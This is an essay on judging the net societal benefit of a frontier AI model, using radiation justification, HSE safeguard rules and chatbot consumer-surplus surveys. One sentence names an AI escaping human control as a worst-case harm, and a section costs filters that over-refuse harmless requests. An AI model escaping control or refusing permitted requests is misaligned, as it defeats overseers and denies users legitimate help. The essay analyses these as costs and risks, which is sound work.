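# Assessing the net societal benefit of a general-purpose frontier AI model

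## What does it mean to ask whether a frontier model does more good than harm?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when its developer builds it. The best-known chatbots and coding assistants run on frontier models. "General-purpose" distinguishes these models from older AI systems that do one job each, such as filtering spam or reading number plates. *International AI safety report 2025* (Australian government, 2025) lists writing, coding, translating and generating images among the tasks that general-purpose systems can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which the systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, which enables them to perform a variety of tasks.

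Three users might bring different tasks to the same model. A man in his seventies pastes in a letter from his hospital and gets an explanation he can follow. He pays nothing, and nobody else learns that it helped. A software company has the model write and test part of a payroll program, and can count the wages this saves. A third user asks for weaknesses in a water utility's computer network. That user may be the utility's own engineer or someone who wants to break in, and the model needs much the same skill to help either one.

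Asking whether the model does more good than harm means asking about these three and everybody else at once. An assessor of a single-purpose tool can start from its purpose, and safety standards make writing down the intended use an early step. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this is not enough for frontier AI, because what a model can do depends on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the software around it, and because methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. Their paper is about risk, but assessing benefit is difficult for the same reason, since nobody has a complete list of good uses.

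### The justification test

Specialists in radiation protection call the overall question justification. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity whose recommendations underlie most national rules on radiation, adopted the principle in 1977, according to ICRP's *Task Group 124*, a working group that is now reviewing how to apply it. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (Publication 103) gives the current wording: "Any decision that alters the radiation exposure situation should do more good than harm." For a new activity, this means that nobody should introduce a source of exposure unless it brings the exposed people, or society, enough net benefit to offset the radiation harm.

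When the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) assesses whether an activity is justified, it considers all the costs, benefits and risks, and it notes that radiation harm will sometimes be a small part of the total. It requires only that the net benefit be positive, and considers the search for the best alternative to be beyond the job of a radiation authority. The net benefit is to society as a whole, so an activity can be justified even if it leaves some individuals worse off. Governments usually make the judgement, and they may have to revisit it when new information or technology becomes available. Barring exceptional circumstances, ICRP rejects a few activities without weighing their costs and benefits, such as adding radioactive material to toys or cosmetics.

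The test applies to a whole practice. Once a practice has passed, ICRP applies a second principle, optimisation, which means keeping exposures as low as reasonably achievable given economic and social factors. Particular safeguards are chosen at this second stage, and different rules can apply to them, such as one that requires a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

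Governments apply this test to real technologies. On 13 March the UK government (2026) published *The Secretary of State’s decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification*, its judgement on whether the benefits of a new nuclear reactor, the Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor, outweigh the harms. The benefits were lower carbon emissions, a more secure energy supply and economic gains. The environment secretary weighed them against the harm to health from radiation, the radioactive waste, the damage to the local environment and the risks of accident, terrorism and nuclear proliferation. She concluded that the benefits were greater.

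### The vocabulary, with a swimming pool

Running the same test on a frontier model requires a few terms from economics and risk analysis. A town council considering an outdoor swimming pool needs the same terms, and its calculations are easier to follow.

Suppose the pool would have 50,000 visits a year at £4 a ticket, and that the average swimmer would have been willing to pay £9. The £5 difference is **consumer surplus**, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Over a year it comes to £250,000, which appears in nobody's accounts. The pool's accounts would show £200,000 in ticket sales and £230,000 in costs, a loss of £30,000, so a private company would not build it.

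The neighbours would pay £40,000 a year to be rid of the shouting and parked cars. This harm is a **spillover**, which is a benefit or harm to people other than the product's maker and its user. A café across the road, for example, may benefit more from the pool than the pool's owner does. Subtracting the pool's loss and the neighbours' £40,000 from the swimmers' surplus leaves £180,000.

Somebody could also drown, even after the council hires lifeguards and marks the deep end. The risk that remains after the chosen safeguards are applied is called **residual risk**. If the council values it at £20,000 a year, the total falls to £160,000. Because the justification test comes first, the council has to forecast this figure before hiring anybody. The UK government was in the same position with the reactor. It found the risk of accidents acceptable largely by pointing to the safety rules and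 inspections that any operator would face later.

These figures assume that nobody would swim without the pool, which is probably wrong. The **baseline** is what would happen otherwise. If half the visits would have gone to an older pool in the next town, where swimmers get a surplus of £3 a visit and tickets just cover the extra costs, then £75,000 of the benefit would have arisen anyway, and the new pool adds £85,000. If some of the children would instead have swum in the river with nobody watching, the baseline includes drownings that the pool prevents, and the total goes back up. **Net societal benefit** is all benefits minus all harms and costs, to everyone affected, compared with a stated baseline.

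The baseline for a frontier model is what would happen if its developer did not build it, or built it but did not release it. Most people would then use an older model, a rival's model, a search engine or a patient colleague. The man with the hospital letter pays nothing, so the model's full value to him is consumer surplus, but only the part he could not have got from those other sources counts as net benefit. As with the pool, the developer's profit or loss is a poor guide to the net benefit.

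### What is the thing under assessment?

A technology can do more good than harm overall even when a particular use of it is pointless. ICRP, for example, distinguishes three levels at which the medical use of radiation has to be justified. At the most general level, ICRP takes for granted that using radiation in medicine does patients more good than harm. Professional bodies and health authorities then judge a defined procedure, such as a chest X-ray for people with certain symptoms. Finally, a doctor judges whether a particular patient should have the procedure, and has to check, among other things, that the information is not already available.

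An assessment of AI might cover the technology as a whole, comparing a world with frontier models to one without them and counting every benefit and harm they bring. It might instead cover one developer's programme, meaning the series of models a company builds and what it does with the proceeds. A model that harms hardly anyone may fund a far more dangerous successor, or safety research that other companies use. An assessor who looks only at that model will miss both effects.

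A narrower choice is to assess a single model, or, narrower still, a single model released in a particular way. A developer can keep a model for its own staff, offer it through an online service that the developer can monitor and withdraw, or publish its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) so that anyone can download and alter it. Published weights let researchers study a model closely and let people use it without sending their data to a company. But they also let malicious users remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. The same model could therefore do more good than harm as an online service but not as a download. A model that never leaves the company is an awkward case because it can still cause accidents, while the public gets little of the benefit directly.

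The choice of baseline can reverse the answer even when every assessor calculates correctly. In an example with invented numbers, three developers have nearly identical models. The first such model in the world brings a benefit of 10 and a harm of 15. Each further model adds a benefit of 1, because competition lowers the price, and no extra harm, because anyone who wants to misuse such a model already has one. Each developer takes the other two models as given and finds that its own adds a benefit of 1 and no harm, so all three models pass. When the three are assessed together against a world with none of them, the benefit is 12 and the harm is 15, so they fail.

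Conversely, a beneficial technology can include a model that isn't worth having. For instance, a model might duplicate what its rivals offer and add one dangerous skill that they lack.

How a practice is defined may also determine whether anyone weighs its benefits against its harms. British law requires a justification decision only for a new "class or type of practice". When the UK government consulted the public on the Rolls-Royce reactor, about a fifth of the 50 respondents thought it belonged to an existing class, and some respondents cited its similarity to reactors already in use. The government ruled that it was new, because no small modular reactor operates in the UK and the design differs from the larger ones it had already approved. Had it ruled otherwise, the reactor might not have needed a new decision. AI developers often release new versions of their models, some under new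 names and some as quiet updates. Under a similar law, someone would have to decide which of these were new practices, and developers would have an interest in the outcome.

Some respondents wanted a narrower definition that stated the reactor's site, or whether sea or river water would cool it. The government refused, saying that other regulators assess local effects separately. In a speech reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026), a minister explains that any actual project still needs environmental permits, a nuclear site licence and planning consent. Few countries, if any, put a frontier model through a comparable series of licences, so they would have to rely much more on a broad approval at the first stage.

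The UK government also saw no reason to limit the number of reactors on a site, because it assumed that their effects would grow in proportion to their number. That assumption looks doubtful for AI. A million copies of a model can push down wages in a trade, while one copy cannot. Harm from misuse does not grow in proportion to the number of users either, because a single malicious user may do most of the damage. An assessor would therefore need to include the expected scale of use in the definition of what is being assessed.

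This problem is still unresolved in radiation protection too. ICRP (2025) reported in October that Task Group 124 was exploring whether the three medical levels could work for some uses of radiation outside medicine.

The best rule is probably to match the unit of assessment to a decision that somebody can make. A developer can choose to release a certain model in a certain form, and a government could forbid it, but no single body can decide on the technology as a whole. The natural unit is therefore one model, in one form of release and at a stated scale. AI developers already do some assessment of this kind. But the example of the three developers shows what this rule can miss, so somebody, presumably a government, would also have to assess models together from time to time.

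### Why the sum is hard to do for AI

A nuclear reactor's main product is energy, which has a price, and there is also an agreed measure of the harm from radiation. The ICRP puts the combined harm from cancer and heritable disease at about 5% per sievert, the unit of radiation dose, so an estimate of dose gives at least a rough estimate of illness. Nobody has a similar conversion rate for AI.

The benefits of a frontier model are diffuse, and much of the total may come from small gains, such as a few minutes saved or a clearer letter, across an enormous number of people. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) warns against adding up very small radiation doses over long periods, because the totals can mislead. Someone assessing a frontier model can hardly avoid adding up small benefits, since leaving them out would exclude most of the users. Most of these benefits are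 also unpriced, so sales figures can't be used to measure them. People will also find uses for a model that its developer did not think of. Those uses are part of the model's value on the day of release, but no survey of existing users can reveal how much they are worth.

Researchers can study records of everyday harms such as fraud or bad advice, but the worst possible harms have no record. No model has helped someone cause a pandemic, or escaped human control and done damage on a similar scale, so an assessor cannot use past cases to estimate how often such events would happen. The UK government could at least appeal to the nuclear industry's safety record.

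So the benefits and harms that an assessor can estimate with some confidence, such as a company's saved wages or the losses from a known type of fraud, may not be the ones that determine the result. Radiation protection has only part of this difficulty and has not solved that part. The questions before ICRP's task group include how to value benefits to health, the economy and society, and how to compare them with harms, including harms from exposures that may never happen.

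## Why does weighing a whole model differ from costing one safeguard?

In Britain, one authority decides whether a type of reactor should exist, and another decides how safe it has to be. The environment secretary made the first decision for the Rolls-Royce reactor, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the safety regulator, examines the safeguards. ONR cannot currently consider the wider social benefits of nuclear power, although ministers promise in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to change this. A safety inspector can often reach the right answer without considering those benefits, but a minister probably could not. We can show why with a little algebra.

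### The two tests as formulas

Let B be the benefit of a model, R its residual risk and C the cost of its safeguards, all in the same units and against the same baseline. R is an expected value, so a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 1,000 counts as 100. (Putting a figure on a catastrophe is much harder than this makes it sound.) The justification test asks whether

B − R − C > 0

The safeguard test looks at one measure at a time. If measure i costs cᵢ and removes an amount of risk rᵢ, the developer has to adopt it unless

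cᵢ > k × rᵢ

Here k, the disproportion factor, is a number above 1. When k is 3, the developer has to spend up to £3 to remove £1 of expected harm. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, k is 1.

The safeguard formula omits the model's benefit, B, because B is the same with or without the measure. The net benefit is B − R − C without the measure and B − (R − rᵢ) − (C + cᵢ) with it. Adding the measure therefore changes the net benefit by rᵢ − cᵢ, which the inspector can calculate without knowing how beneficial the model is.

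This changes if the measure makes the model less useful. Suppose a filter refuses some harmless chemistry questions along with the dangerous ones, and the lost answers were worth bᵢ. The developer then has to adopt the filter unless cᵢ + bᵢ is more than k × rᵢ. Even so, the inspector needs to value only the lost answers, not the rest of B.

Real safety guidance works the same way. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, includes an example about a chemical plant in its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*. The plant will run for 25 years, and each year it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Using 2003 values, including £1,336,800 for each death, HSE finds that eliminating this risk is worth £9,283. It then multiplies this by 10 and concludes that the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. HSE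 does not give the plant's product or profits because the answer doesn't depend on them.

### Where gross disproportion comes from

The factor k goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of an underground road in a coal mine. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a legal charity's summary, explains that under the Coal Mines Act 1911 the owner was liable for a breach unless he could prove that preventing it was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner had to compare the risk with the sacrifice, in money, time and trouble, needed to avert it, and would escape liability only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

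HSE interprets this as a bias towards safety and believes the bias should grow with the risk, though it admits that no authoritative case law settles the point. It has no formula for k, but it cites a rule of thumb from its evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The rule allowed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. According to the checklist, a factor above 10 is unlikely. These figures are old, and HSE's 2001 guidelines for inspectors are now in the National Archive, but they give an idea of how large k can be.

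### Every required safeguard, and the model still fails

Suppose that a model has a benefit of 100 and an initial risk of 150, and that k is 3. Its developer could adopt three safeguards, none of which makes the model less useful.

| Safeguard | Cost | Risk removed | Highest cost the rule can demand | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better security for the servers that hold the model | 5 | 30 | 90 | Yes |
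| A team that looks for criminal use of accounts | 20 | 25 | 75 | Yes |
| A new data centre hardened against foreign spies | 60 | 10 | 30 | No |

The developer improves its server security and hires the team. These measures cost 25 and reduce the risk by 55, from 150 to a residual 95. The net benefit is 100 − 95 − 25 = −20.

So the developer has taken every measure that the rule requires, and an inspector who checked only the safeguards would find nothing wrong, yet the model still does more harm than good. The safeguards were worth having, since without them the net would have been −50. Building the data centre as well would lower the net to −70. No combination of the three available safety measures makes it positive.

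The tilt towards safety can even turn a net benefit into a net loss. If the benefit were 130, the same model would have a net benefit of +10. Suppose a fourth safeguard then becomes available that costs 25 and removes 10 of harm. The rule can require the developer to spend up to 30 to remove that much harm, so the developer has to adopt the safeguard, and the net benefit falls to −5. The developer could not avoid this by arguing that the safeguard makes the project unprofitable, because HSE does not accept a project's financial viability as a reason for leaving a measure out.

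Not everyone thinks a separate justification test is necessary. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, which he led for the British government, the economist John Fingleton (2025) recommended abolishing the separate justification process for new light-water reactors, the most common kind. He argued that other regulatory stages already serve its purpose. Checking safeguards cannot be one of those stages, as the example shows. But Fingleton took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given, so ministers had already decided that the activity was worthwhile. For a frontier model, somebody would still have to make that decision.

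### Could withholding the model count as a safeguard?

A natural fix is to count not releasing the model as one more safeguard. Withholding it removes all the residual risk, so perhaps the safeguard rule could also serve as the justification test.

In the example with a benefit of 100, this gives the right answer. Withholding the model forgoes the benefit of 100 but saves the 25 that the other safeguards would have cost, so its net cost is 75. Since withholding removes 95 of risk, the rule requires it.

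The rule gives the wrong answer when the benefit is 250. The risks and safeguards are as before, so the net benefit is 250 − 95 − 25 = +130, and the model easily passes the justification test. Withholding it would cost 250 − 25 = 225, which is the lost benefit minus the saving on safeguards. The rule can require costs of up to 3 × 95 = 285 to remove a risk of 95, so it would keep this model off the market.

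The repaired rule allows release only when B − C is greater than k × R, whereas the justification test requires only that B − C be greater than R. For this model, the benefit must exceed 120 to pass the justification test and 310 to satisfy the repaired rule. The rule would therefore block any model with the same risks and safeguards and a benefit between those figures, even though the model would do more good than harm. With k at 10, the rule would require a benefit above 975.

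HSE largely avoids this problem by treating closure separately from safeguards. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"), the only way to eliminate a risk entirely is to stop the activity, and HSE links that step to whether the risk is tolerable. Some risks are too high to accept, and under the checklist a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify them. Below that level, HSE says it could not reject a design if doing so would prevent a business from achieving its essential purpose. It would have to ask how to make the design safer, although it expects such cases to be rare. HSE can therefore stop a chemical plant that is too dangerous, but it does not assess whether society needs the chemicals.

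### Does a tilt towards safety belong in the test of a whole model?

The justification test could also be weighted toward caution. An assessor might require the benefit, minus the cost of safeguards, to be at least two or three times the residual risk. In radiation protection, ICRP requires only that the net benefit be positive, but frontier models may warrant a stricter test.

There is a good case for tilting the assessment toward safety. Estimates of rare disasters are poor, and HSE defends its tilt partly because it compensates for imprecision when mistakes would kill the most people. HSE adds that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely but severe events, and the worst harms from AI fit that description well. The developer will also probably make the estimates, and it earns money only if the model is released. Finally, a developer can still release a model it was wrong to withhold,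 but it cannot take back weights it has published.

The *Edwards* rule weighs an owner's money against other people's safety. It seems fair to make a mine owner spend £3 to spare the miners £1 of harm, since the owner profits from the mine and the miners might die in it. But the benefits of a frontier model mostly go to other people, and they may include saved lives. Ignoring money, suppose a model would save 200 lives through earlier diagnosis and cause 95 deaths through accidents and misuse. With k at 3, each death would count as much as three lives saved, so the rule would require withholding the model, because 200 is less than 285 (3 × 95).

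Some people would accept that, because they think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone. They may be right, but this ethical claim needs its own defence, which a factor borrowed from workplace safety doesn't provide.

Economists have long been uneasy about the tilt even for single safeguards. In *ALARP—What does it really mean?*, Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) set out to resolve the conflict between gross disproportion and conventional social cost–benefit analysis, which recommends a safety improvement only if it costs no more than it is worth. The UK government uses both approaches. For public spending on risk, its *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends wider use of evidence-based values for preventing deaths, partly to curb measures whose benefits do not justify their costs.

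The whole-model test probably shouldn't include the tilt as a fixed multiplier. An assessor can account for uncertainty in R instead. HSE's checklist warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more, and asks companies to show how their conclusions change with different inputs. For the model with a benefit of 250, tripling the residual risk gives 250 − 285 − 25 = −60, the same result as k = 3, because both triple R. But evidence can narrow the range for R. If tests showed that the residual risk was at most 150, the model would pass by 75 even on that pessimistic figure. With k fixed at 3, it would still fail unless the central estimate of R also fell.

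The same goes for aversion to large accidents. HSE says that society is more averse to one accident that kills 10 people than to 10 accidents that kill one each. An assessor who agrees can give the large accident a higher value within R, where others can see the figure and argue about it. Using a multiplier to correct for developers who shade their estimates would penalise honest estimates as much as dishonest ones. It seems better to have somebody else make or check the estimate.

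Britain is reconsidering the tilt for single safeguards too. In 2011 the Supreme Court judge Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, in a passage that the law firm Burges Salmon quotes. Fingleton notes that lawyers disagree about whether this remark is binding. He calls the UK an international outlier and wants a plain proportionality test. One factor in his version is whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity, which would bring B back into the safeguard test.

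The UK government accepted his recommendations in principle, but its detailed response is more cautious on this point. The government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers, and says that the change must maintain the existing level of protection. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of Fingleton's 47 recommendations by the end of September. Some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

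TPR's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes to go further, dropping its 50-year-old requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and relying on fixed limits. The commission's chairman compares the requirement to telling drivers to obey the speed limit and also to drive as slowly as is reasonably achievable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replies that companies would lose an incentive to keep up the practices that protect workers and the public. A fixed dose limit would take no more account of an activity's benefits than the current requirement does.

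### How much evidence each test needs

An assessor can often apply the safeguard test with very rough estimates. In the worked example, better server security costs 5 and removes 30 of risk. Even if it removed only 2, the rule would still require it, because the rule could demand a cost of up to 6. The verdict on the whole model is much more sensitive to error. If the residual risk were 74 instead of 95, the net benefit would be +1 instead of −20. A similar error in B would also reverse the result, and B is the hardest figure to measure for a product that many people use for free.

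Inspectors usually don't have to estimate costs and risks themselves. HSE believes that most of their judgements involve comparing what a company does with established good practice, for which somebody has already considered both. For a new technology without relevant good practice, inspectors may have to compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. AI developers could build up good practice for safeguards in the same way, for example by agreeing on how to protect a model's weights. It is hard to see an equivalent for deciding whether a new model is worth having, because each model changes the world that the next one is released into.

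### Harms and benefits that the safeguard test misses

In the worked example, the three safeguards together would remove 65 of the initial 150, and nothing on the list would reduce the other 85. Some of that might be lost wages in a trade that the model disrupts, or the harm done when a rival rushes out its own model in response. The safeguard test leaves out any harm that no known measure would reduce, however large it is. HSE's approach leaves out more, because its inspectors look only at the kinds of harm that the relevant law covers, usually to health, safety and welfare, and at hazards that a company could reasonably foresee and do something about. The justification test has to include the harms that are left out.

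The safeguard test can also miss benefits. HSE's checklist counts reductions in risk to workers, the public and the wider community, but the only costs it counts are what the company pays or loses, not costs to the public. If a machine guard slows production, for example, HSE includes the factory's lost output.

Omitting consumer surplus may matter little for a chemical plant, but it could change the decision for a chatbot. A filter might cost 2 to run, lose the developer 3 in sales and remove 10 of risk, but refuse so many harmless requests that users lose 40 of consumer surplus. Under HSE's accounting the filter costs 5, well below the limit of 30, so the developer has to install it. Its full cost is 45, which is too much even with k at 3, and it lowers the model's net societal benefit by 35.

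Leaving out users' losses also makes the cost of withholding the model look far too low. If the developer receives only 80 of the model's benefit of 250, HSE's accounting would put that cost at 80 − 25 = 55. This is less than the 95 of risk that withholding removes, so the rule would require withholding even without any tilt toward safety. Anyone who adapts the safeguard rule to AI should probably count users' losses as well as the developer's.

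### Safeguards that interact

The amount of risk that a safeguard removes depends on what is already in place. Suppose the rule requires a safeguard if it costs no more than three times the risk it removes. Two filters cost 40 each, and either one alone would remove 30 of risk, but together they remove only 35 because they catch mostly the same requests. If the model has no filter, either one is within the limit of 90. Once the developer has installed one, the other removes only 5 more, so its limit is 15 and the rule doesn't require it. But the two together cost 80, which is within the limit of 105 for removing 35. Whether the developer has to buy the second filter therefore depends on whether the rule is applied to each filter in turn or to both together.

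HSE tells its staff to compare each option with the present situation, and expects the company to choose the option or combination with the lowest residual risk, provided the cost isn't grossly disproportionate. On one reading, that means buying both filters, although the extra one costs eight times the harm it prevents. The opposite problem arises when measures work only together. For example, keeping records of suspicious conversations and employing a team to read them are each useless without the other. Both measures fail when tested separately, even if together they would be the best safeguard available.

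How the assessor groups the safeguards doesn't affect the justification test, because R and C are totals for the model as the developer would release it. But the assessor has to estimate R with all the safeguards in place together. Adding the separate estimates for the two filters would give a risk reduction of 60 instead of 35, which is enough to make a model that fails the test appear to pass.

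Safeguards at different companies can also interact. A filter may send malicious users to a rival whose model has weaker protection. When a measure moves a hazard from one group to another, HSE subtracts the new risk from the measure's benefit, so this filter would get less credit than it would if judged only on its own developer's records. Fingleton found a similar problem in the British nuclear sector, where delaying safety improvements at a dockyard could make operations at sea less safe. Each organisation has a duty to reduce only the risks it controls, and none has to reduce the total. He wants the Ministry of Defence to take responsibility for reducing the total risk from the country's nuclear submarines and warheads.

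## How much are today's models worth to the people who use them?

The benefit B in the formulas above was an invented number. For a real model, a large part of B is its users' consumer surplus. Economists can estimate this, even for a free product, by asking people for the smallest payment they would take to give the product up. This amount is their **willingness to accept**.

Suppose somebody pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $50 a month to her. If she gives it up, she also stops paying, so any offer above $30 a month to give it up leaves her better off. Her willingness to accept is therefore $30, which is her consumer surplus.

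### From one survey question to $172 billion

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied this method to chatbots in the United States. They surveyed users in July 2025 (1,491 responses after data cleaning) and March 2026 (1,908). They asked whether people would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, for one month starting the next morning in exchange for a sum of money. Each person answered yes or no to one offer, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

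Most people find a yes-or-no question easier than naming a figure. But one answer says little about the person who gave it, since somebody who turns down $50 might have wanted $60 or $6,000. The researchers therefore estimate the spread of valuations from the whole sample. They fit a logit curve, a standard S-shaped curve for yes-or-no choices, to the answers at the seven offers:

P(accept p) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

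Here p is the offer in dollars, and α and β are the two numbers that make the curve fit best. A higher β means acceptance rises faster as the offer grows. The curve reaches one half when α + β ln p = 0, so the median user's willingness to accept is e^(−α/β). In March 2026 this was $11.48 a month.

The mean takes one more step. A user who wants at least $80 refuses every offer below $80, so she adds exactly $80 to the area under a graph of refusals. The mean is therefore the area under the whole refusal curve, which the researchers cut off at their highest offer:

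mean = ∫ from 0 to 500 of [1 − P(accept p)] dp

This gave $98 a month in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying by the number of users and by 12 months gives the annual consumer surplus:

- July 2025: $98 × 98.78 million × 12 = $116 billion
- March 2026: $124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172 billion

Separate research found that the share of American adults using generative AI rose from 48% to 56%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the number of users by applying these shares to the population aged 18 to 64, which leaves out every user over 64.

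Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion would have come from the higher valuation per user even if the number of users had stayed the same, and about $20 billion would have come from the extra users at the old valuation. The remaining $5 billion comes from the two changes combined. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the $172 billion figure but gives $112 billion for a year earlier, slightly less than the original paper does.

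The researchers' institute, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, now publishes updates. *What is generative AI worth?* puts the annual surplus at $183 billion for July 2026. Individual valuations had slipped a little since March, so the growth must come from more people using the tools. At $124.50 a month each, a surplus of that size would take about 122 million users, and at a lower valuation it would take more. The average valuation could have fallen because the new users were casual ones, even if existing users valued the tools as much as before.

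### Why the mean is eleven times the median

The median user in March 2026 would have given up every chatbot for a month for about the price of lunch. The median was lower in July 2025, at $3.39 according to the paper's table (its text also gives $2.27), and a smaller survey in December 2024 found a median of $0.52. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of users value the tools very highly. With other characteristics held constant, the median was $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones, and $9.10 higher for people who used AI at work than for those who didn't.

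Recovering the curve shows how much this minority matters. A median of $11.48 and a mean of $124.50 imply a very flat curve, with a β of about 0.41. On this curve, more than a quarter of users would quit for $1, while about 18% would refuse $500. More than two thirds of the mean comes from the part of the curve above $100, so the total depends heavily on where the researchers cut off the curve.

| Highest valuation counted | Mean per month | Annual total |
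|---|---|---|
| $100 | about $38 | about $53 billion |
| $500 (the published estimate) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $202 | about $279 billion |

Without a cut-off, the total would be infinite, because the area under a curve this flat grows without limit. That result reflects a gap in the data, not the value of chatbots, because seven offers can't show how high the highest valuations go.

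Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider the $500 limit conservative, since 12% of respondents refused even that much. A programmer who relies on these tools could indeed lose far more than $500 in a month without them. But the fitted curve has 18% refusing $500, so it may overstate the share of people with high valuations, who contribute most to the mean. The estimate for this group also rests on few people. If the seven offers were about equally common, about 270 people saw the $500 one and about 33 refused it. Some of them may have refused because they didn't believe a stranger would pay them $500 to stay off ChatGPT.

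The blogger stevenc81, in *What AI is actually worth*, points out that multiplying the median by the number of users gives only $16 billion. The mean is still the right average for estimating the total, because a total has to include everybody. In the swimming pool example, a few swimmers with bad knees might value the pool at £100 a visit, and the council would be wrong to ignore them just because the median swimmer would pay £6. The median is useful for showing that the typical user would hardly notice a month without AI, or thought so when asked.

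### Answers about imaginary money

Nobody in these surveys lost access to anything or received the money. People often answer differently when a choice is real, which economists call hypothetical bias, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list it among their limitations. They expect the bias to be similar in each survey, so they trust the change between surveys more than the level. The change is useful for tracking the growth of AI but doesn't help much with the justification test, which needs the level.

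Willingness to accept also tends to exceed willingness to pay, the most a person would give to obtain the same thing. This is partly because people dislike losing what they have, and partly because income limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. In a 2002 review that stevenc81 cites, the ratio averaged about 7 to 1, and dividing by 7 would reduce the $172 billion to about $24 billion. He adds that only about 50 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay for a subscription, and asks why the rest won't pay $20 for something they supposedly value at $124.50.

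The point about subscriptions is weak because a free user who declines to pay $20 shows only that the paid version isn't worth $20 more to her than the free one. She may value the free version at any amount. The 7-to-1 ratio is an average across very different goods, and nobody knows whether it applies to chatbots.

Still, the choice between the two measures matters. The researchers use willingness to accept because their respondents already have access to AI, and it is the appropriate measure for a good that people already possess. Willingness to pay seems more natural for an assessor deciding whether to release a new model, because nobody has that model yet, and it would probably give a lower figure. Willingness to accept would fit better if a government were considering whether to withdraw a model that people already relied on, so the same model could fail the test before release and pass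 it afterwards.

Some of the other errors would make $172 billion too low. People might want more than twelve times the monthly sum to give up AI for a year, since it is easier to put tasks off for a month. Respondents may also have forgotten about the AI inside search engines and customer service systems. But the estimate could be too high if the respondents value AI more than most people do, because people who take online surveys are probably more attached to digital products than the average American. The researchers limit this problem by surveying only AI users and taking the number of users from another source, but the users they surveyed could still value AI more than other users do.

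Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their study as "not a full welfare analysis". It omits producers' gains and all spillovers, including addiction, changes in people's expertise and effects on the rate of scientific discovery. In the justification test, the $172 billion is an estimate of one component of B for one country, with nothing subtracted for R or C. The estimate also covers all AI tools together, and a user who lost only one could switch to another.

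### Comparing the value with revenue

The researchers conclude that consumers receive most of the gains from generative AI, since the surplus is about 12 times revenue of $14.2 billion. They describe the $14.2 billion as the worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2025, excluding sales to businesses. Their source doesn't support this description. The figure is a forecast of worldwide "end-user" spending on generative AI models in 2025, which the research firm Gartner (2025) published in July of that year. Gartner's analyst discusses the spending of organisations, so much of the money presumably came from businesses.

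The periods also differ, since the surplus is from March 2026 and the spending is from 2025. Gartner (2026) now puts spending on models at about $13.0 billion for 2025 and forecasts $28.3 billion for 2026. The surplus is about 6 times the 2026 forecast.

A broader count of revenue narrows the gap further. stevenc81 adds an estimated $37 billion of spending by American businesses in 2025 to about $12 billion of consumer subscriptions, for a total of $49 billion. That is more than two fifths of the $116 billion surplus for that year. However, businesses buy AI mainly for benefits that a survey of consumers doesn't capture, so this comparison makes the surplus look too small relative to spending. The fairest comparison is probably with the $12 billion of subscriptions alone. Even stevenc81's reduced estimate of the 2025 surplus, about $20 billion, is larger than that. Consumers may well get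 more than they pay for, then, but the ratio of 12 to 1 is unreliable.

Revenue matters less for the justification test than this debate suggests. A subscription fee is a cost to the user and income to the developer, so it cancels out when an assessor adds up everybody's gains and losses. The developer adds its profit to the total, as with the swimming pool, and a company can have huge revenues while making a loss.

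### Products that their own users wish away

A deeper problem is that the survey uses the wrong baseline. Respondents imagine losing AI while everyone else keeps it, but to judge the technology as a whole, we need to compare the present world with one in which nobody has it. The two comparisons can give opposite answers. For example, a student might need to be paid $50 to leave a social network that all her friends use, and still wish it had never existed.

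Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, put this into a simple model. Let u(x, X) be a person's well-being in money terms, where x is 1 if she uses a product and 0 if she doesn't, and X is the share of other people who use it. For a free product, there are two ways to measure what it is worth to one of its users:

- value of her own access = u(1, X) − u(0, X)
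- value of the product's existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

Willingness to accept measures the value of a user's own access. If other people's use makes life worse for those who abstain, u(0, X) is lower than u(0, 0), and willingness to accept overstates the product's value to her. If her access has positive value but the product's existence has negative value to her, she is in a situation called a product market trap. She uses the product because others do, but would be better off if nobody did.

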